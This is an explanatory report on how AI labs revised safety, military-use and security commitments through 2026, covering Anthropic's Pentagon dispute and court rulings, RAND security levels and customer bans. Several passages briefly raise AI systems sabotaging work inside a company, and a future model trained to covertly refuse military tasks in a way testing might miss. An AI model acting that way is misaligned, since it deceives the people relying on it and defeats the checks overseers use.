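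But the same pressure also made the promise effective. Karnofsky himself credits the old RSP with getting many separate teams to cooperate on safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons. He thinks most of that effect came from having a public goal that leadership supported, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews can motivate people almost as well as the threat of a halt. Mowshowitz doubts that missing an aspiration will ever look bad enough to have the same effect. The ASL-3 safeguards do not resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic built them while both the public goal and the threat of a pause were in place.

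### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They saw three choices for a company that could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and rely on the footnote about rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third choice, and they valued the reports on internal models because no other leading company published anything similar in a structured way.

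They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would ever pause. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took a danger seriously, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then justifies the release will attract much less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public reports.

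Chris Painter of METR, the organisation that first proposed such policies, also had mixed views. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

Williams and Freund also identified promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve any release above a certain level of ability. The collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic did not make these promises, because neither would have required the company to stop. The researchers added that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

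### What changed after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, dated 2 April, addressed the complaint about pausing. Its wording, kept in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), states that Appendix A does not prevent the company from holding back a model in other circumstances, and that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification. The company had always been free to pause, and the new sentence does not require it to, so the answer to the example of the careless rival stays the same.

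Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This partly answered the criticism that Anthropic evaluates its own work. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to depend on whether a model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

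On 8 July, version 3.4 made some disclosure rules stricter and others looser. Anthropic must now say so whenever it removes something from a public report. But it needs to share the full text with only 200 employees, whereas it had previously promised to share it with all staff with regular clearance.

The July revision also changed the definition of a highly capable model, and therefore when Anthropic could have a duty to delay. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and better methods make it three times as effective, a ninefold gain overall. Progress would have doubled in speed if a single year brought about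 an 81-fold gain, which would take two years at the earlier rate.

Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would have expected and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research. If a shortage of chips would have halved the speed of progress but AI tools kept it steady, progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, but Anthropic would not count this as a doubling. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating.

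## How were limits on military use rewritten?

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary to discuss promises in the company's usage policy that the American military wanted removed. Four leading companies, including Anthropic, had already loosened their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025. Two of them gave competition between nations as a reason.

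### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm. Its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) found that OpenAI had deleted "military and warfare". The new policy barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

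The old wording appeared to bar armed forces from using ChatGPT for any purpose. Under the new wording, an army could use it to write software or summarise reports, provided the work didn't count as causing harm or developing weapons.

OpenAI first presented this as an edit, and its list of changes described the new page as "clearer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix would not comment, The Decoder reported, on whether the ban on harming others excluded military use in general, although a clearer policy should have made that question easier to answer.

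OpenAI soon gave a more substantial reason through a spokesperson, who said that some national security work fitted its mission and that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. Army Technology quotes the spokesperson as saying it had been unclear whether the old rule on "military" uses allowed such projects.

Neither explanation mentioned China, a race or American leadership, though OpenAI may have had the rivalry in mind. Altman's op-ed about democratic and authoritarian AI came six months later.

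OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason for the change. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower rule could give the company access to the lucrative defence market. This is compatible with OpenAI's own account, since the DARPA project was useful security work and also gave it a relationship with the Pentagon. Verdict reported that the managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the timing, citing the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

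### Anthropic writes exceptions into contracts

Anthropic kept its general rules but made exceptions for particular customers. Its June 2024 announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, described contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies".

Those agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The other restrictions in the general policy, including those on designing or using weapons, still applied.

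Anthropic said it was adapting its contracts to the needs, missions and legal powers of governments, and hoped AI would help elected governments serve the public and promote peace. It did not justify the exceptions by the need to beat a rival state, although four months later Amodei called for democracies to seek military superiority through AI.

Anthropic's public policy now has a general version of this exception, which lets the company tailor its restrictions for a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commentary on the terms, notes that this makes Anthropic the sole judge.

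The exceptions also grew. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Readers of the public policy could see that Anthropic might make exceptions, but not what it had agreed with a particular agency.

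### Meta exempts the American government

Meta's terms for Llama, its family of downloadable models, prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, according to Mobile World Live. In November 2024, Meta made the models available to US agencies and contractors working on national security. It offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In one early project, Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

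Meta's stated reason was competition between countries, not with rival companies such as OpenAI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that responsible uses of open models would help establish the United States "in the global race for AI leadership". The argument also suited Meta's business, because Clegg hoped American open-source models would become the world's standard, and Llama was Meta's candidate.

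Meta could have argued more simply that its ban on military use was hard to defend because it restrained only law-abiding users. Anyone can download Llama, so a foreign army can ignore the ban while an American contractor obeys it. This argument would hold whichever country was ahead in AI.

### Google deletes its pledges

Google's limits were the oldest of the four. In 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published a set of AI principles, including four kinds of work it would not pursue:

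- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons designed to hurt people;
- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms;
- uses that contravened international law and human rights.

This list was still online on 30 January 2025, according to an archived copy cited in a news report republished by Jewish World Review, but Google had removed it by 4 February. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the new principles, which promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". A company could build a weapon and still keep that promise, as long as it supervised the work.

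Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the update in a blog post, writing that AI had become much more widespread and that companies in democracies needed to serve government and national security customers. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership amid complex geopolitics. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2025). They did not mention the promises Google had just deleted.

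The deletion came two weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration, so another possible explanation is that Google wanted to please the new administration. The claim that democracies should lead is a reason to sell useful software to democratic armies, but it gives little reason to drop a promise about surveillance that violates international norms, since democracies are supposed to respect those norms.

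On the same day, Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework, in which it appealed to the behaviour of other developers rather than to competition between countries. One likely reason for the difference is that the two documents had different audiences, since the principles affected what Google could sell to governments.

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Reason given at the time | National competition mentioned? |
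|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses | No harming people or developing weapons | Clearer rules, and room for work such as the DARPA project | No |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The general usage policy | Selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | Governments have particular missions and legal powers | No |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare, nuclear or espionage uses | US agencies and contractors, and some allies, may use Llama for national security | Security, and American leadership in a "global race" | Yes |
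| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight and due diligence | Wider use of AI, and democracies should lead | Yes |

OpenAI dropped the plainest ban on military use without citing national competition. The companies that changed their rules later did cite it, which fits the spread of that argument through Washington during 2024.

### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

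Anthropic was already supplying the military when its dispute with the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company had obtained a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of similar size that summer. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

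In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

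When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it in court.

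### Anthropic refuses twice, for different reasons

Amodei rejected the demand on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but refused to remove either limit.

He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He supported lawful intelligence work against foreign targets but thought that using AI to monitor Americans in bulk was incompatible with democracy. He also thought the word "lawful" offered too little protection. The government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life and do so for huge numbers of people.

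Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly about reliability. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not dependable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable, and he said the Pentagon had not accepted. Better models and proper oversight could remove this objection, but a more capable model would make the surveillance problem worse.

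Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, denied that the military wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to use autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Common Dreams. If that was true, Anthropic's limits should have been easy for the Pentagon to accept. But Anthropic found that the Pentagon's latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, Fortune (2026) reported.

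The Pentagon's better argument was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander would have good reason to dislike having to call a supplier during an operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

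### Both sides appeal to national security

Amodei began his refusal by saying he believed in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He listed Claude's uses in intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and mentioned the revenue Anthropic had given up by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. After the government imposed its sanctions, he told CBS News that the country had to defend itself against adversaries "like China and like Russia" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

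Anthropic used the rhetoric of national competition to defend a limit on military use. It argued that if the aim of staying ahead of autocracies is to protect democracy, democracies should not adopt the surveillance that makes autocracies dangerous. The argument is coherent, though it also helped Anthropic present itself as patriotic while refusing a request from the military.

In the posts that announced the sanctions, Trump accused Anthropic of endangering troops and trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Neither mentioned China or an AI race. Their argument was about who commands the armed forces, and it did not depend on competition with other countries.

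In these public statements, Anthropic appealed to competition with other states, while the government appealed to national security. The dispute therefore wasn't simply a case of rhetoric about an AI race defeating a safety rule.

### The sanctions

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

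The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. Amodei had said the supply chain label was reserved for adversaries of the United States and had never before been applied to an American company.

The government's justification was a four-page memo from Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He called Claude a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also cited Anthropic's conduct in the press and an occasion when one of its executives questioned the use of its technology in an operation. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

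The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic also continued talks with the government in other areas. In April, it began offering government partners access to Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

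The Pentagon's two threats did not necessarily contradict each other, though Amodei had said they did because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. An army can depend on a product while distrusting the company that makes it, and the dependence would make the distrust more worrying. The email is harder to explain, because someone who seriously expected a company to sabotage military systems would probably not be close to signing a contract with it.

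### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on supply chain security, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California case covered Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, and the supply chain risk designation under an older law, which defines such a risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

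Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic on 26 March and a final one on 27 August. In the final ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

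By August, the government had retreated from its central technical claim, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic can supply a new model, but the Pentagon and cloud companies test each one before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

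Lin permanently blocked the sanctions but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company, a distinction that Popular AI (2026) emphasises in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. The Pentagon could therefore insist on its "all lawful uses" clause, but could not impose these wider penalties on a company for rejecting the clause and criticising the government.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

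On 25 September the court upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

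The two rulings concern different laws, but the judges also approached the evidence differently. Lin looked for a concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage Claude and found none, while the majority in Washington accepted the Pentagon's fear as reasonable.

That fear makes the most sense for future models. Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model the Pentagon already has, but it could train the next one to refuse certain military tasks, and testing might miss this. Any supplier could do the same, including one that signed the contract and kept its objections private. Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do.

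On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

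### What the dispute meant for rival labs

Commercial competition gave the Pentagon much of its bargaining power. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other suppliers were available. His January order applied to all of them, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same "any lawful use" clause if they wanted new Pentagon contracts.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. His comment is poor evidence of how well the arrangement worked, because he was describing a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss.

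The memo does point to a difference in method. Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, and the company could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do nor enforce the limits technically. A safety layer is usually software that monitors a model or blocks some of its answers, so it could work even if the customer ignored the rules. But if the contract allows every lawful use, the customer can object whenever the software blocks a lawful use. A company that wants a dependable limit would need both the contractual right to refuse and a way to know when to use it.

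Google was in a weaker position to refuse than it would have been a year earlier. Under its old principles, it could have told the Pentagon that its published policy ruled out work on weapons or abusive surveillance. After the principles changed in February 2025, it would have had to make a new decision to refuse, at the risk of similar treatment.

### Should the old bans have stayed?

The best argument for changing the policies is that democracies need capable armed forces, and blanket bans kept useful technology from them for little benefit. This argument does not depend on competition between nations. OpenAI's old wording made it unclear whether a project to secure software that critical infrastructure depends on was allowed. Meta's could have stopped a technician from using its models to find a fault in an aircraft. Elected governments also answer to voters and courts for how they use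 force, while a software company mostly answers to its owners.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, takes this argument further. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical technology. The military would face a real problem if every supplier set and interpreted its own list of forbidden uses.

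The argument against the changes is that they removed a public check. A published ban gives employees, journalists and legislators something definite to hold a company to. Under Google's new principles, critics who could once ask whether a product was a weapon must instead ask whether Google's oversight was "appropriate", which is largely for Google to decide. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the new language was vague and barely acknowledged what the company had removed.

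On 26 February 2026, more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits on military use of its Gemini models similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Their request would have restored some of the limits Google had deleted a year earlier. Far fewer people signed this letter than the Project Maven letter, which had more than 3,000 signatures, though signatures are a poor measure of what the rest of a workforce thinks.

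In March, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Its other supporters in court included former military leaders, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations. Thayer filed the only brief listed as supporting the government.

National defence is a strong argument against a total ban on military use but a much weaker one against a narrow ban. The Pentagon used Claude widely while Anthropic's two limits were in force, and it identified no supply chain risk until March 2026. Anthropic was therefore a useful military supplier despite the limits. The Pentagon can reply that it does not know which lawful uses it will need in a future war. That reply is more persuasive for autonomous weapons, because an enemy might deploy them first, than for surveillance of Americans, where a rival state's progress gives little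 reason to relax the limit.

Congress could end much of the disagreement about surveillance by banning the government from buying Americans' personal records without a warrant. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then no longer permit the main practice Amodei described. He noted that these purchases had already drawn opposition from both political parties. Until such a law exists, the protection depends on the contract terms that each company and the Pentagon are willing to accept.

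## Where has the same argument made commitments stricter?

The argument from national competition can also support stricter rules, because a country that wants to stay ahead in AI has to stop its rivals from stealing or copying its models. Anthropic used this reasoning in September 2025 when it refused to serve companies under Chinese control. The argument has had less visible effect on promises about model weights. None of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI has unconditionally promised to protect its weights from a state that sets out to steal them.

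### Why guard the weights from a rival state?

Most of what a company pays for when it trains a model ends up in the weights. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs, but still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND puts the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

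A company might fear that someone who steals its model would use it to cause a catastrophe, or to catch up in AI. These fears call for different levels of protection. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from a model that can only help novices build weapons, so the risk of catastrophe gives the company little reason to guard that model against the state. But the state's AI developers might learn a great deal from it. National competition is therefore a reason to protect any valuable model, even one that isn't especially dangerous.

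Companies may also tighten security because of commercial competition. RAND points out that they have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, so tighter security isn't necessarily a response to China.

### RAND's security levels

RAND consulted more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. It defined five security levels by which attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and a company's own employees.

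At level 4, a company should stop most standard operations by the leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hackers, who can carry out more than a hundred of them a year. Level 5 is for the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so at level 4 a company uses hardware to limit how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which would give staff time to notice. Level 4 also requires a company to have four independent layers of security, occasionally test employees' integrity and vet investors. Level 5 requires eight layers, and models that customers aren't using must be stored on a completely isolated network.

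The experts disagreed most about these two levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Measures that would slow research and collaboration were the most controversial.

Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few were perhaps starting on level 4.

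IFP, a think tank in Washington, cites national competition to argue for much stricter security. It proposes a national effort to reach security level 5 and protect America's "strategic AI assets" from theft, tampering and sabotage. The 2026 paper *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements.

### What the companies promise about states

| Company and date | Promised security | Theft by states |
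|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Strong protection against most thieves (ASL-3) | Covers broad, untargeted attacks but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | At least ASL-3, and research into stopping the best-resourced attackers | Recommends roughly RAND's level 4 to the whole industry for more dangerous models, but does not promise it |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | RAND's level 2 with additions, for models that could help people cause severe harm | Recommends stronger security for models that could replace its researchers, but may accept less if it matches other companies |
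| OpenAI, April 2025 | Security controls for models that reach the High threshold | Does not specify which attackers it would stop |

In 2023 Anthropic wanted to make its model weights expensive even for a state to steal. In October 2024 it excluded states that specifically target the company from the attackers its ASL-3 standard covers. It reasoned that testing should confirm the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. That reason concerns only the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic had also been trying to stop China from catching up, it would have had a reason to keep those states in the standard.

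Anthropic's 2026 recommendations come closer to the argument about competition between nations. Anthropic recommends strong security for models that could automate research, partly because rapid progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". But it adds that parties to a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. So an agreement that bound a rival state could reduce the security a company needs, which is a reason to seek one rather than race.

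In February 2025, Google DeepMind added recommended security levels to its framework to identify where it most needed to prevent theft (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its 2026 additions to level 2 cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind applies its security test before developing a dangerous model further, as well as before release, which makes sense because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

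OpenAI's framework requires security controls at the High threshold for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, includes the wish that OpenAI had named the attackers it planned to withstand and had adopted RAND's security level 5 as a goal.

OpenAI strengthened its security in 2026 while developing Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access and better encryption of the weights among the new measures. OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside organisations running riskier tests. It tied these measures to Astra's hacking ability, and some of them would help contain a dangerous model as well as keep out thieves.

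### Anthropic's exception for insiders

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard again. The standard had excluded from the threats it covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign state, willingly or under pressure. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. It still promised to guard against other employees.

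Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) than from theft. It also thought that relatively few employees could steal the weights. For models that could automate research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft.

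Eight days later Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, and critics accused the company of weakening the standard just before having to meet it. The critics had no proof that Anthropic would have failed the old version, and they acknowledged that it might have used temporary measures.

The critics also doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not said how many employees the exception covered. They pointed out that outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so if Anthropic could not protect its models from its own privileged staff, it might not be able to protect them from the criminal groups that the standard still covered. They also objected that a hostile state or a careless company could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

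Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for a model that helps novices with biological weapons, but weaker for one that can do research. Two months earlier, the company had asked the White House to tighten chip controls to keep China from catching up. If slowing Chinese AI research is worth restricting chip sales, it is also a reason to guard against an employee who might give China a model that can do research.

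### Refusing Chinese customers

In mid-2024 OpenAI warned software developers in China that it would start blocking their access to its models. It said only that it did not support access from the region, and gave no safety or competitive reason. ChatGPT was still unavailable in China a year later, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the lack of OpenAI's products had spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. A block meant to hold back a rival country can therefore also shield that country's companies from competition.

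Anthropic's rule goes further because it depends on who owns the customer. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies were still using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. The Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred businesses controlled by unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. The ban includes any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions.

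Anthropic's security concern was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees want, and that the companies might use Claude to build products that end up serving a hostile military. Its competitive concern was that the companies could use Claude to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

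Ownership is a sensible test if the worry is legal pressure on the owner, but it predicts poorly how a customer will use a model. The rule excludes a harmless Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore and does not exclude a wholly American company that might misuse Claude.

Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The article describes the ban as the first time a major American AI company publicly barred customers because of foreign ownership. The potential loss of revenue is some evidence that Anthropic took its stated reasons seriously, but the company also gains if a future competitor cannot learn from Claude.

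### Rules against distillation

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, without stealing its weights. RAND lists it among 38 methods of theft. At level 3, RAND recommends limiting how many answers a model gives to each account, and detecting and blocking suspicious requests. A determined competitor could spread its requests over many accounts, so a company also needs to know who its customers are, and a ban based on ownership can help with that.

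Distillation can be a safety risk because the copy might have the original model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But in October 2024 Anthropic dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models, those at ASL-2, from distillation. It said these models had not yet reached harmful levels of ability, although distillation remained a concern for more capable ones.

Less than a year later, Anthropic cited distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities, as one reason for excluding Chinese-controlled companies. Its new rule applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous. Under the safety framework, copying mattered only if the copied abilities could cause serious harm, but competition gave Anthropic a reason to prevent the copying of any good model.

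### Which safeguards does the argument support?

Fear of a rival state gives AI labs a reason to keep models and knowledge out of foreign hands through better security, greater secrecy and checks on customers. It does not settle whether a company should release its weights. Meta argued that open models would strengthen American leadership, but guarding a company's own copy of a model is pointless once anyone can download it.

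The argument also gives companies a reason to disclose less. RAND's level 4 measures include treating details of the security system as sensitive. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company remove information from its public Risk Reports to comply with export controls or national security restrictions. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full description of a company's defences would help thieves, but secrecy also leaves outsiders with less evidence of whether the company has kept its promises.

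Keeping research secret could have more serious drawbacks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that someone can pass on an important idea in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Protecting such ideas at the higher security levels would require isolated facilities and substantial restrictions on ordinary research. Those restrictions could also make it harder for safety researchers at different companies to check each other's work.

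Competition between nations is a reason to delay a model mainly when the company's security is not ready. If a rival could steal the model as soon as it was trained, the company would in effect be building it for the rival. Anthropic's 2023 promise to strengthen its security before training an ASL-3 model fits this reasoning. But if the weights are already secure and the company wants more time to test whether the model deceives its users, competition is a reason not to wait, because the rival can use that time to catch up.

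The argument also gives a company little reason to limit its own government. RAND mostly assumes that a state thief is foreign, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home. If a company guards its models to keep its country ahead, that goal alone gives it no reason to refuse a request from its own military. Monitoring Americans in bulk would not help China catch up, so when Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance to the Pentagon, it had to argue that the purpose of staying ahead was to protect democracy.

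## Why did labs begin to call for a slower pace in 2026?

In June 2026, four months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic called for an option to pause AI development that would let developers verify that their rivals had stopped too. OpenAI replied that democratic governments should set the pace. By the end of November, both companies had held back models of their own and proposed rules that would make their competitors do the same. Anthropic still argued that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states, but it no longer treated this as a reason against slowing down.

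### From "impossible" to an option

As recently as January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it was basically impossible to slow AI development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, contrasts this view with Amodei's later position. Amodei had already accepted the argument that China would jump ahead in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, though he also thought export controls could give labs more time for safety work.

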